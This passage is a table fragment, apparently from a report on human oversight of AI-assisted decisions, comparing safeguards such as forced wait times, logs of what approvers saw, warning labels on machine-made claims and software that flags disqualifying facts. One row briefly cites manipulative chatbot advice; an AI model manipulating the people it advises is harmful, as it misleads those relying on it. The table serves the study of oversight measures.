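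| Minimum decision time | Indirect: 30-second wait for advice | Similar to other forcing designs | Five seconds, or any wait after the advice |
| Logs of what the approver saw | Past inquiries | Help to reconstruct errors | Whether they improve decisions |
| Marks on machine-made claims | Indirect: chatbot warnings | Fewer people followed manipulative advice | Correct claims; alert fatigue |
| Software that looks for disqualifying facts | Proposals, one report of anomalies caught | Unknown | Shared errors; less careful reviewers |
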